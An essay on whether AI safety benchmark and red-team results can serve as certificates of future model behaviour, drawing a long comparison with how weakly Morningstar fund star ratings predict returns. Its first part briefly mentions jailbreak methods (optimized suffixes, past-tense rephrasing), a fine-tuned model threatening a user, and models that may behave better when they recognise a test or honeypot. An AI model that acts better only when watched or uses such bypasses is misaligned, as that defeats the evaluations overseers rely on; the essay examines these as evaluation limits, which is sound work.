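# Reading past AI safety evaluations as certificates of future behavior

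## What an AI safety evaluation records and what a certificate promises

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of how an AI model behaves, or of what it can do, with a stated rule for scoring the results. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and university groups run them too. The results then reach people who had no part in the testing, such as a company choosing a model for its product, an insurer pricing the risk that the product goes wrong, or a regulator deciding whether the developer has done enough. They all want to know what the model will do in the future, but the results only record what it did on one occasion.

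*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. It first tested several models on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, without adding any jailbreak. None of the responses from Qwen-7B-Chat, a small Chinese chat model, counted as harmful under the study's scoring rule.

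A company that wants to put the model behind a customer help desk would like this to mean that no customer will get a dangerous or shameful answer. An insurer would like it to mean something about how many claims to expect over the policy year and how bad the worst one could be. A regulator would like it to mean that millions of people, some of them malicious, can use the model without serious harm. These are different predictions, and none of them follows from 520 old answers without further assumptions. The regulator's version probably needs the most.

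### Benchmarks, red-teaming and system cards

AdvBench serves as a benchmark, meaning an evaluation with a fixed set of inputs that testers run the same way on many models. The usual summary of such a run is a harm rate, the share of inputs on which the model gives an output that the scoring rule counts as harmful. (Research on jailbreaks calls the same fraction the attack success rate.) A typical version for AdvBench appears in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026):

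harm rate = number of responses judged unsafe ÷ 520

The judge there is Llama-Guard-3-8B, itself a language model. It checks each response against eight categories, such as hate speech, scams and malicious code, and marks the response unsafe if it violates any of them. A crude insult and a working piece of malware each add one to the numerator of the harm rate, so the rate counts unsafe responses without measuring damage, which is already a problem for an insurer.

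In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave and change their approach as they learn which attempts fail. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance on automated evaluations from Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes red-teaming as a separate activity. It also excludes how to interpret results, which is what a buyer most needs.

The two methods can give very different results on AdvBench. According to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the researchers who released the set in 2023 found that models with safety training refused the bare requests almost every time. The same researchers then achieved attack success rates above 80% by appending program-optimized strings of text to the requests. A clean result on the bare requests is therefore roughly what one should expect from any model with decent safety training. The test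 can still identify models that fall short of this. In the run that Qwen-7B-Chat passed, DeepSeek-7B-Chat gave safe answers to only 54.8% of the requests.

A red team's failure to find problems does not show that a model has few of them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. They add that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use.

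Developers publish both sorts of results in a system card, the document in which they report their evaluations of a model at release, usually with details of its training and known limitations. They keep much of what they learn in internal testing private.

### What every result depends on

Each number in a system card comes from testing one version of a model, in one configuration, on one set of inputs, under one scoring rule, on one date. Changing just one of these can turn an alarming result into an excellent one.

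The most dramatic examples come from changes in configuration. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a model for cybersecurity work, which its developers ran on 400 harmful prompts from another benchmark, HarmBench. The model passed on 54.25% of the prompts with no system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of a user's message. It passed on 93% with a system prompt, and on 98.25% when a separate filtering model was also added. Failures fell from 183 to 28 to 7, although the underlying model was the same. Pangu-Embedded-7B, another model in the AdvBench run, gave safe answers 99.8% of the time in its ordinary mode and 75.0% in a mode where it reasons at length before answering.

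Sometimes a model's safety score reflects none of its own behavior. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on the same 2,680 harmful prompts, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00. Moderation software on the API, the interface through which customers' programs reach a model, had blocked every prompt before it reached either model. The evaluation used the same prompts and judge for all 14 models, but it measured a filter in two cases and the model's own behavior in the other twelve. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure everywhere is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

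The choice of inputs matters nearly as much. Naphade and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of the benchmark's 2024 edition and scored both sets with one judge. On English prompts the average score fell by only 0.06, but Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62, which took it from fourth place among the 14 models to ninth. Llama 3.3 70B went up slightly. Even the size of a prompt set can mislead. For *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), researchers pooled AdvBench with other collections, filtered out near-duplicates, and ended up with 360 of its 520 requests. To the extent that the discarded ones repeat each other, 520 answers carry less information than the number suggests. (Accounts of the set differ even on who wrote it: the 2026 review describes the requests as hand-curated, while the researchers who pooled it attribute them to an uncensored language model.)

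An evaluation's result also depends on its scoring rule. When Pangu-Embedded-7B ran in its reasoning mode, 86.2% of its responses counted as explicit refusals but only 75.0% as safe, so at least 11.2% were refusals that were also unsafe. Counting refusals would have made the model look safer. Models sometimes become incoherent after further training, and examples in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) show that safety verdicts on incoherent answers are unreliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a low harm score from one evaluator does not guarantee safety and that a high score does not show that anyone was harmed.

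An evaluation record needs both the model version and the date, because models change. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, training it further on a dataset they chose. One fine-tuned copy threatened to kill the user for voting, and the researchers had seen nothing like it from the original. The safety card proposed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has fields for the test set size, judge model and evaluation date, without which a result is hard to use, and a warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to derived models.

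### What certification adds

A certification is a statement, meant for others to rely on, that a system meets a standard. Unlike a test record, it covers future use. A record of "no harmful outputs on these 520 prompts, in March" can remain accurate even if the system starts producing harmful outputs in April, but a certification that the system is "safe for customer use" could then be wrong.

A buyer who reads a system card and asks nothing further is treating it as a certificate, even if nobody formally issued one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency, is meant to help evaluations inform procurement, though the agency acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, says that high-stakes decisions on regulation,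 funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results. It recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A certificate's claim never fully matches the tests, because it covers a future period that nobody has tested.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that brief, separates a measurement from its interpretation and from the claim someone bases on it. Counting a model's harmful outputs is a measurement. Counting them on high-stakes medical questions and interpreting the result in a clinical context makes it an evaluation of safety in that domain. "Ready for deployment" is a claim, and it needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the count. The same count can be good support for a narrow claim and almost worthless for a broad one, so it makes little sense to call an evaluation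 valid without naming the use.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists, who have studied tests for much longer than AI researchers have, distinguish two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the trait it is named for. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome.

AI research has paid some attention to construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one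 example.

Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat the two as separate. Separating them seems right for certificates, because a test can have either one without the other. The two perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live have poor construct validity as measures of model safety, but a buyer who will reach the same model through the same filtered API could reasonably use them to forecast what will happen when its users send similar prompts. Qwen-7B-Chat's clean result may accurately measure willingness to refuse blunt harmful requests and still forecast very little about a help desk where users rarely make such requests.

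A certificate needs predictive validity above all. Checking for it is slow and awkward because someone has to measure how the system behaved after release.

### Four steps from a test score to future behavior

Reading a clean result as a forecast means taking four steps, each with an assumption of its own.

The first step in the inference is to generalize from the sample to all inputs of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions tested, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider set. Statistical methods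 can handle this step if the sample is fair, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling, even as part of their method. Even with a fair sample, 520 answers without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of around one in two hundred.

Next comes the step from test inputs to real use. Suppose that real traffic is a mixture of different kinds of input, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and that the model's harm rate on each kind is h₁, h₂ and so on. The harm rate in use is then

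H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A benchmark of blunt harmful requests estimates one of the h's. It does not measure the w's, or the h's for long conversations, other languages, or a person in distress who asks for nothing forbidden. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point about ability in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They note that a model that gets 60% of a standardized set of cybersecurity questions right will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. The most direct remedy is deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that it gives informative estimates of misbehavior after release.

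Extending a result from the tested version to later ones is a different kind of inference. Sampling theory does not cover it, because an updated or fine-tuned model is a new object. Someone can test the new model or give a reason to think this particular change was harmless, but a larger sample from the old version does not help.

The last step is from behavior under test to behavior when nobody is testing. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will be accurate about the test but misleading about its behavior elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "honeypots", tests that give a system an apparent chance to do harm undetected. A honeypot provides strong evidence when the system behaves badly but much weaker evidence when it behaves well, since a sophisticated system might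 recognize the trap. This worry hardly applies to a small chat model like Qwen-7B-Chat, but it may be the hardest of the four to settle for the most capable models.

Strengthening one step does little for the others. For example, running 52,000 blunt requests instead of 520 would greatly narrow the sample's margin of error but add no support for the other three assumptions.

### The evaluation gap

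Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They trace this gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. Second, benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behavior in use. In one study they cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, no one can design tests for every failure in advance. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to bypass some models' safety training.

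Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. That assessment rests on evidence from before December 2025. Newer results from deployment simulation are more encouraging, so some evaluation methods are probably closer to the standard of those industries than others.

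### The comparison with fund ratings

Mutual fund ratings are a useful comparison because people have relied on them for decades while researchers tracked how the funds later performed. Morningstar, an investment research company, gives funds one to five stars for past risk-adjusted return relative to similar funds. Investors strongly favor highly rated funds, but the ratings only weakly predict later returns. The comparison is imperfect because funds compete for relative rank, so a rating is useful if it merely sorts better funds from worse ones. Safety depends on absolute rates and rare disasters, and the best-ranked model in a bad group may still be unsafe to release.

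## How well fund ratings predict returns

### How Morningstar awards stars

Morningstar awards stars by a formula that ranks funds on their risk-adjusted returns, after sales charges, within categories such as funds that buy shares in small, fast-growing US companies. In each category, the top 10% of funds get five stars, the next 22.5% get four, the middle 35% get three, the next 22.5% get two and the bottom 10% get one. The top tenth therefore get five stars even if every fund in the category lost money.

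The risk adjustment penalizes uneven returns. Kräussl and Sandelowsky (2006), in *The Predictive Performance of Morningstar's Mutual Fund Ratings*, give the full formula. At the level of risk aversion that Morningstar assumes for a typical investor, it becomes

score = [average over all months of 1 ÷ (1 + x)²]⁻⁶ − 1

where x is the fund's return in a month over and above a risk-free investment. A fund with an x of 1% every month scores 12.7% a year. A fund that alternates between +6% and −4% has the same monthly average but scores only 7.8%. Compounding alone would bring it down to 11.0%, and the rest is the penalty for volatility.

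A fund needs three years of history to get a star rating from Morningstar. Morningstar rates older funds separately over the past three, five and ten years, then combines the results. For a fund at least ten years old, the ten-year rating counts for 50%, the five-year rating for 30% and the three-year rating for 20%. Morningstar points out that the latest three years still count the most, because they fall inside all three periods. If each month within a period counts equally, they account for 53% of the overall rating (0.5 × 3/10 + 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.2).

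A fund's rating also depends on which funds it is compared with. Until June 2002 Morningstar ranked funds within four very broad classes, such as all US stock funds together. When cheap, unfashionable "value" stocks did well, most value funds got high ratings regardless of who ran them, an effect Morningstar calls a "tail wind". It now ranks funds within much narrower style categories (64 at the time of Kräussl and Sandelowsky's study). *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings* (Morey, 2000) describes an international fund that went from three stars in October 1996 to five in January 1997, after an earlier change in which Morningstar stopped comparing international funds with American ones. Another went from two stars to four.

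### Regression to the mean

A fund's past return comes partly from things that last, such as its fees and perhaps its manager's skill, and partly from things that don't, such as luck. Funds at the top of a ranking have usually had more than their share of luck, so their next results tend to be closer to average. If scores have the same mean and spread in both periods, and past and future scores have a straight-line relationship, then

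expected future score = mean + r × (past score − mean)

where r is the correlation between scores in the two periods. An r of 1 would mean that funds keep their places exactly, and an r of 0 that the past score carries no information. A negative r would mean that winners tend to become losers, which does happen with funds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation r between a fund's current and future ratings is 0.2 and the mean rating is three stars. A five-star fund then has an expected future rating of 3 + 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 3.4 stars, and a one-star fund has an expected rating of 2.6. The gap between them shrinks from 4 stars to 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of the funds in the top tenth would stay there at the next rating, and about 5% would fall to the bottom tenth. If r were 0, both shares would be 10%.

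With a correlation this low, higher-rated funds do better on average, but most five-star funds still disappoint their buyers. Much of the public argument about star ratings comes from people citing one of these facts as if it refuted the other.

Benchmark rankings of AI models can also regress toward the mean. Kimi K2 ranked lower on the rewritten AIR-BENCH prompts, which may be partly because the original prompts happened to suit it.

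Regression to the mean may not explain the whole decline of top-rated funds. *The Kiss Of Death* (Morey, 2005) examined US stock funds of the 1990s in the three years after each got its first five-star rating. Their performance fell sharply, as expected of funds picked at the end of an exceptional run. But they also took more risk, so some managers probably changed how they invested after getting the rating.

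### What studies of later returns found

The standard early test is Blake and Morey's *Morningstar Ratings and Mutual Fund Performance* (2000). One of its samples was the 635 diversified US stock funds that were rated and open to new investors in January 1993. Blake and Morey followed them to the end of 1997 and calculated each fund's Sharpe ratio, which is its average monthly return above Treasury bills divided by the volatility of its returns. The average ratios, from five-star funds down to one-star funds, were 0.28, 0.30, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.20.

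Funds with one or two stars went on to earn significantly lower returns than funds with three or more, but the differences among three-, four- and five-star funds were not statistically significant. Blake and Morey found much the same in samples from other years. The figure for one-star funds in the 1993 sample is uncertain because it rests on only seven funds. It may also overstate their performance. When a fund closed, the researchers filled in its remaining months with the average return of similar funds, and a fund about to close would probably have done worse.

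They also replaced Morningstar's formula with a plain ranking by past Sharpe ratio. Among the 269 funds with ten years of history, the top group in this ranking had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 over the next five years, against 0.34 for Morningstar's five-star funds. Whatever predictive power the stars had seems to have come from the past returns themselves, with Morningstar's formula adding almost nothing.

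Morey got a more favorable result when he and Aron Gottesman tested the reformed ratings in 2006. They tracked 1,902 US stock funds that had a rating on June 30, 2002 for three years, adjusting for sales charges and for funds that closed. Each additional star went with better performance, according to LeCompte's summary in *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Rating System Works?* Morey said in Kiplinger's *What Do Morningstar's Stars Really Tell Us?* that he hadn't expected this, and he blamed flaws in the old method for the earlier results.

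The reform probably does not deserve the credit. Robert Huebscher, who runs a newsletter for financial advisers, objected in ThinkAdvisor's *When You Wish Upon a Star* (2010) that the stock market mostly rose during those three years. His firm calculated how often a fund would beat another with one star fewer. The ratings were reasonably predictive in 2004–2006, but not over the three years to September 2009, which included a crash and a recovery. Huebscher later reported in Advisor Perspectives' *Morningstar versus The Wall Street Journal* (2017) that, across five types of fund, the fund with the extra star won 50.6% of the time.

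That figure sounds slightly worse than it is. One star is a small difference, and a group with a higher average return will still lose many comparisons between individual funds if returns within each group vary a lot. But Huebscher has a good reason for using it. An investor can't buy every five-star fund, and the group's average is not much help in choosing one or a few.

Kräussl and Sandelowsky are more critical. They examined ten years of ratings starting in March 1995 and concluded that the stars predicted returns no better than a random walk, and that the 2002 reform made them worse. To compare the two systems, they used ratings from the three months before and after the change, so that both sets of funds faced nearly the same market afterwards. This seems a fairer test of the reform than comparing Morey's two studies, which cover different decades. But it doesn't explain why Morey and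 Gottesman found such an orderly ranking in 2002–2005, and the disagreement is hard to resolve from the published summaries.

The largest study comes from Morningstar. In *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* (2016), Ptak, Davidson and colleagues ran two tests on worldwide data from January 2003 to December 2015. They kept closed funds in the sample, which had 43,698 funds by the end.

The first test was whether stars predicted a fund's return in a single later month, after removing the effects of fees and common risks. Five-star stock funds beat one-star stock funds by 1.03 percentage points a year, and the gap for bond funds was 1.09 points. The bond result was statistically solid, but the stock result was weaker because neither the lead of five-star funds over three-star funds nor the shortfall of one-star funds was significant at the usual 5% level.

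The second test is closer to what an investor experiences. Ptak and colleagues grouped funds by stars and tracked each group's average return, with no adjustment for fees or risk. Over three years, five-star stock funds gained 27.74% and one-star stock funds 25.78%. Over five years, with all types of fund combined, five-star funds gained 29.22% and one-star funds 28.56%, while four-star funds gained the most, at 29.65%. Across all the periods they examined, five-star funds outperformed one-star funds by an average of about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $25 in the first year on a $10,000 investment.

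Ptak and colleagues call this "moderate predictive power". That fairly describes the one-month results for bonds but seems generous for anyone who holds a fund for five years.

### The Wall Street Journal dispute

*The Morningstar Mirage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Grind, McGinty and Krouse, 2017), traced the ratings of more than 10,800 funds back to 2003. Of funds with five stars overall, only 12% did well enough over the next five years to earn five stars for that period, and 10% did badly enough to earn one. Half of the funds that gained a fifth star for the first time lost it within about three months.

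The 12% figure should be compared with chance. Morningstar gives five stars to 10% of funds, so a fund picked at random has about a 10% chance of earning them. Phillips (2017) made this point in Morningstar's defense in *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog*. Using the ten-year figure of 14%, he argued that choosing a five-star fund raises the odds of holding a future five-star fund by 40%. On the five-year figure, the improvement is 20%. He also noted that in the *Journal*'s own data, five-star funds later earned higher ratings than four-star funds, four-star funds earned higher ratings than three-star funds, and so on down.

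The 10% baseline is approximate because funds close and new ones open. If a fifth of funds close within five years and new funds of the same quality replace them, a fund picked at random from the original list has only an 8% chance of earning five stars later, counting closure as a failure. A result of 12% looks better against that baseline than against 10%. If closed funds are excluded instead, the baseline returns to 10%, but groups whose weak funds have closed look stronger than they were.

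According to Financial Advisor's *Morningstar Responds to Paper's Scathing Criticism of Its Fund Ratings*, the *Journal* found that five-star funds averaged 3 stars ten years later, three-star funds 2.5 and one-star funds 1.9. No group averaged more than the middle rating, which suggests, as Phillips argued, that funds outside the original list earned many of the best ratings. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 4 stars to 1.1, so most of the original difference disappeared, but the ratings still predicted later ratings better than the 12% figure alone would suggest.

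The results also depended heavily on the type of fund. Among US stock funds, the largest group by assets, 7% of five-star funds earned five stars over the next five years, and more of them earned one star. Among taxable bond funds, 16% of five-star funds earned five stars and 8% earned one. Indexology Blog's *Getting What You Pay For* (2017) points out that Morningstar had also found, in its own analysis, that the ratings were less predictive for US stock funds than for bond funds and funds that hold a mixture of assets.

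Phillips has the stronger argument on the statistics. The stars weakly predicted how funds would perform, and the *Journal*'s reporters conceded that most five-star funds did somewhat better than lower-rated ones. But the reporters were right that many investors take five stars to mean that a particular fund will do well. Morningstar has been inconsistent about whether the stars are predictions. It told the *Journal* that the rating was "not intended to predict future performance", while its chief executive called the system "a better predictor than it ever has been".

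An improvement from 10% to 14% helps someone narrow down thousands of funds. It gives almost no assurance about any one fund, and certificates for AI models are usually about one model.

### Why persistence depends on the category

Persistence is the tendency of funds that ranked high in one period to rank high in the next. S&P Dow Jones Indices measures it every year using returns rather than star ratings. The company earns money from index funds, which compete with the actively managed funds in its study, so it has some stake in the result. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* sorted funds into quarters by their returns over the five years to December 2020, then checked their rankings over the five years to December 2025. The table shows what happened to the funds that started in the top quarter.

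| Category | Funds in top quarter | Stayed in top quarter | Fell to bottom quarter | Merged or closed | Changed style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-yield bonds | 38 | 47.4% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Investment-grade intermediate bonds | 31 | 29.0% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Large-company US stocks | 159 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Small-company US stocks | 113 | 2.7% | 58.4% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
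| US stocks of mixed size | 124 | 3.2% | 17.7% | 9.7% | 50.0% |

Performance persisted among high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, in this period. Of the winners, 47% stayed at the top, although that is only 18 of 38 funds. Among funds that own small companies, r in the formula was negative. An investor would have done better with the worst of these funds, because 31% of them rose to the top quarter, while only three of the 113 winners stayed there and 66 fell to the bottom.

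The last two columns affect how to read these percentages. A fund that merged, closed or moved to another category could not finish in any quartile, so the chance baseline is lower than 25%. About 16% of all the small-company funds that S&P started with ended in the top quartile, as did about 21% of high-yield bond funds. The 2.7% and 47.4% results look just as striking against these fairer baselines. The adjustment matters more for stock funds of mixed size. Half of the winners in that category changed style, so the 3.2% that stayed in the top quartile amounts to about 8% of those that S&P could still rank.

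Unlike S&P, the Morningstar study *Performance Persistence Among U.S. Mutual Funds* (Bryan and Li, 2016) kept every fund in its original category even if it was later reclassified. This method shows what happened to the funds an investor originally had to choose from. S&P's method gives a cleaner comparison among funds that still invest in the same way, but it leaves out many others.

The small-company winners probably collapsed more because of markets than because of their managers. S&P's group mixes funds that buy fast-growing companies with funds that buy cheap ones. If one style does better for five years and the other does better for the next five, many winners and losers will trade places even if nobody's skill has changed. Morningstar tried to remove this same effect from its star ratings in 2002.

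Persistence also varies over time. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The previous year's edition had reported 0%. Very strict definitions of persistence can also mislead. None of the 505 US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, but only about two would have done so by chance. Because r for mutual funds changes over time, anyone using a rating as a forecast would need to know in advance whether the next period will be one of the persistent ones.

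### Bad records predict closure

Funds with bad records are much more likely to disappear. In S&P's data, 23% of US stock funds in the bottom quarter merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter.

Bryan and Li found the same thing over a longer period, from 1996 to 2014, and their results show that it has little to do with predicting success. They sorted funds into fifths by past return and compared the top fifth (past winners) with the bottom fifth (past losers). Among funds that own a broad mix of large US companies, past winners were 22 percentage points more likely than past losers to survive over five years, but 2 points less likely to finish in the top half of the surviving funds. Over ten years, the survival gap grew to 28 points, and the winners' disadvantage in reaching the top half grew to nearly 7. Across 14 categories, winners of the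 past year often did well for another year, but Bryan and Li found no meaningful relationship between past and future performance over long periods.

Fund companies decide whether to shut down a fund or merge it into another partly by looking at its record, because a fund with a bad record is hard to sell. The record therefore helps cause the closure it predicts, but no similar mechanism makes a good record lead to high returns. A bad AI evaluation could likewise predict a delayed or cancelled release because it influences the developer's decision. That wouldn't be evidence that the evaluation can forecast how a released model behaves.

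Some of the funds that closed would have recovered and others would have kept losing, but nobody can know which. Bryan and Li suggest that closures limit regression to the mean among the worst funds, because many of them close before they can improve.

Low ratings may still contain some information about returns. Blake and Morey found lower returns after low ratings, and Blake told Fordham University that the stars predict "the turkeys" well. Later evidence is more mixed. In the five-year figures from Ptak and colleagues, one-star stock funds gained 33.86%, almost as much as three-star funds (33.92%).

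### Fees as a rival predictor

A fund's expense ratio, the share of its assets that its managers charge each year, is a much simpler measure than its star rating. In 2010 Russel Kinnel of Morningstar compared how well the two predict later performance. Low-cost funds beat high-cost funds in every period and on every measure he tested, according to a passage in My Money Blog's *Morningstar Star Ratings vs Expense Ratios*, where he calls expense ratios the most dependable predictor.

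Fees have two advantages over past returns as a predictor. They come straight out of the investor's return, and a fund that is expensive this year will probably be expensive next year. Phillips himself used fees as an example when he defended small improvements in the odds, comparing funds that charge 0.75% a year with funds that charge 0.25%. That half-point difference is about twice the average yearly gap that Ptak and colleagues found between five-star and one-star funds.

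Star ratings may predict returns partly because they reflect fees. Morningstar calculates returns after fees, so low-fee funds tend to get more stars. Ptak and colleagues think this is probably why the gap between high-rated and low-rated funds lasts over longer periods. Fees can't be the only reason, since stars still predicted the next month's returns when fees were controlled for. But Bryan and Li attribute short-term persistence in stock funds' returns mostly to momentum, the tendency of recently rising stocks to keep rising. Fees and momentum together leave little of the ratings' predictive power to attribute to managers' skill.

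### Whether a forward-looking rating does better

Expert forecasts are an alternative to grades of past performance, which may predict poorly. Morningstar has published such forecasts since 2011, first as the Analyst Rating and since 2023 as the Medalist Rating, which runs from Gold through Silver, Bronze and Neutral to Negative. A medal for an actively managed fund means Morningstar expects the fund to beat a relevant index over at least five years, after fees and adjusted for risk. This is a much more definite claim than a star rating, and investors can eventually check it.

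The independent tests concern the older Analyst Rating. Grind and colleagues found that Gold funds averaged 3.4 stars over the five years after their rating, Silver funds 3.3 and Bronze funds 3.0. The order was right again, but the differences were small. A Morningstar spokeswoman objected that the test didn't measure what the analysts had tried to predict, because star ratings account for sales charges and the analysts' ratings do not. The reporters also found that only 5% of the fund share classes that analysts had rated since 2011 ever got a Negative. Morningstar's founder said this was because analysts tend to choose better funds to examine. That may be true, but when analysts almost never give a Negative, their ratings rarely provide the kind of warning that low star ratings sometimes did.

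In 2014, Huebscher's firm compared the first group of Analyst Ratings with fees and found that an adviser would have done better by choosing the cheapest funds than by choosing Gold-rated ones. He called the result inconclusive because US stocks had not had a bear market since the ratings began. An academic study summarized by CXO Advisory found that funds with medals did not significantly outperform funds that analysts had rated "Not Recommended" over one, three or six months. The ratings are forecasts for five years or more, so returns over six months or less are weak evidence of their accuracy.

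Phillips maintained that the Analyst Rating had improved investors' odds even more than the stars had, and Morningstar still describes its ratings as an accurate way to sort funds. The Medalist Rating's promise can't be fully tested until 2028, when the first ratings from 2023 reach their five-year mark.

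## How strongly money follows fund ratings

Star ratings predict returns only weakly, yet investors move a great deal of money in response to them. Researchers measure this response as fund flow, the money investors put into a fund minus what they take out, as a share of its assets. For a single month,

flow = (assets at the end of the month ÷ assets at the end of the previous month) − (1 + R)

where R is the fund's return that month. Subtracting 1 + R removes any growth that came from the fund's own investments. If a fund starts with $100 million, earns 2% and ends with $105 million, investors have added $3 million, and the flow is 1.05 − 1.02 = 3%.

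In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019) calculated flows for 3,432 actively managed US stock funds. Most of their results cover July 1997 to December 2011.

| Stars | Average monthly flow | Months with a net inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.14% | 67.3% |
| 4 | +0.17% | 50.1% |
| 3 | −0.69% | 31.0% |
| 2 | −1.23% | 20.0% |
| 1 | −1.54% | 16.8% |

Five-star funds took in $656 billion over the period, although they made up only 7.4% of the monthly observations.

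Over two years, five-star funds typically take in new money worth more than 75% of their initial assets, while one-star funds lose over a third of theirs to withdrawals, according to *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (Ben-David, Li and colleagues, 2020). The 75% figure is probably too high for an established fund. At the monthly averages in the table, a fund that kept its five stars for two years would grow by about 31% from new money. The 75% figure comes from data for 1991 to 2018 that include funds with as little as $1 million, a tenth of the minimum in the other sample, and tiny funds can grow very fast in percentage terms. Even 31% is a very large response to a rating whose top funds have beaten its bottom funds by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

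### Separating the star from the returns behind it

Five-star funds also have the best past returns, so these averages can't show whether investors respond to the stars or the returns. Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) used an event study, which compares what happened after an event with an estimate of what would have happened without it. They studied 3,388 US stock funds from 1996 to 1999, looking first at funds turning three, when Morningstar first rates them. Investors could already see the fund's returns, so the main thing that changed was the label. A first rating of five stars brought in an average of $26 million more than expected over six months, an increase of 53%. Going from four stars to five brought in an extra $44 million, or 35% above normal, according to Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*.

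*Star Power* (Del Guercio and Tkac, 2008) applied the method to more than 10,000 rating changes. Performance changes gradually while stars change in jumps, so a fund that moves from the 89th percentile to the 91st gains a fifth star with almost the same record. If investors were judging the record, hardly any money should move. The study found that flows followed the change in stars, not the change in performance. Upgraded funds took in more money than expected, and downgraded funds took in less.

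About 11% of funds change rating in a typical month. Ben-David and colleagues found that about 40% of these changes reverse within two months, as funds near a cutoff drift back and forth across it. Many rating changes therefore mean very little, but some money still follows them.

In principle, it can be rational for investors to respond to a fund's star rating. *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* presents a model in which investors form beliefs about whether a fund has better information than the market, and those beliefs settle at a few distinct levels that stars can label. An upgrade then coincides with a jump in money flowing into the fund, even though the star carries no new information. In this model expected performance also jumps, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that three-, four- and five-star funds have often performed about equally well afterwards.

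### Stars compared with other measures of performance

Investors may be using a more careful measure that happens to agree with the star ratings. The obvious candidate is alpha, the part of a fund's return left after subtracting what its exposure to market movements would have earned. A fund that gains 12% when the market gains 10% may have no alpha if it just holds stocks that swing more than the market. More elaborate versions also subtract returns from favoring small companies, cheap companies or stocks that have recently done well.

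Ben-David and colleagues tested how well each measure matched the direction of flows:

score = ½ × (share of "buy" signals with inflows) + ½ × (share of "sell" signals with outflows)

A useless signal scores 50%. Counting five stars as "buy" and anything less as "sell" scored 67.9%. The versions of alpha scored between 58.9% and 60.6%, and the plain return above a risk-free investment scored 57.0%.

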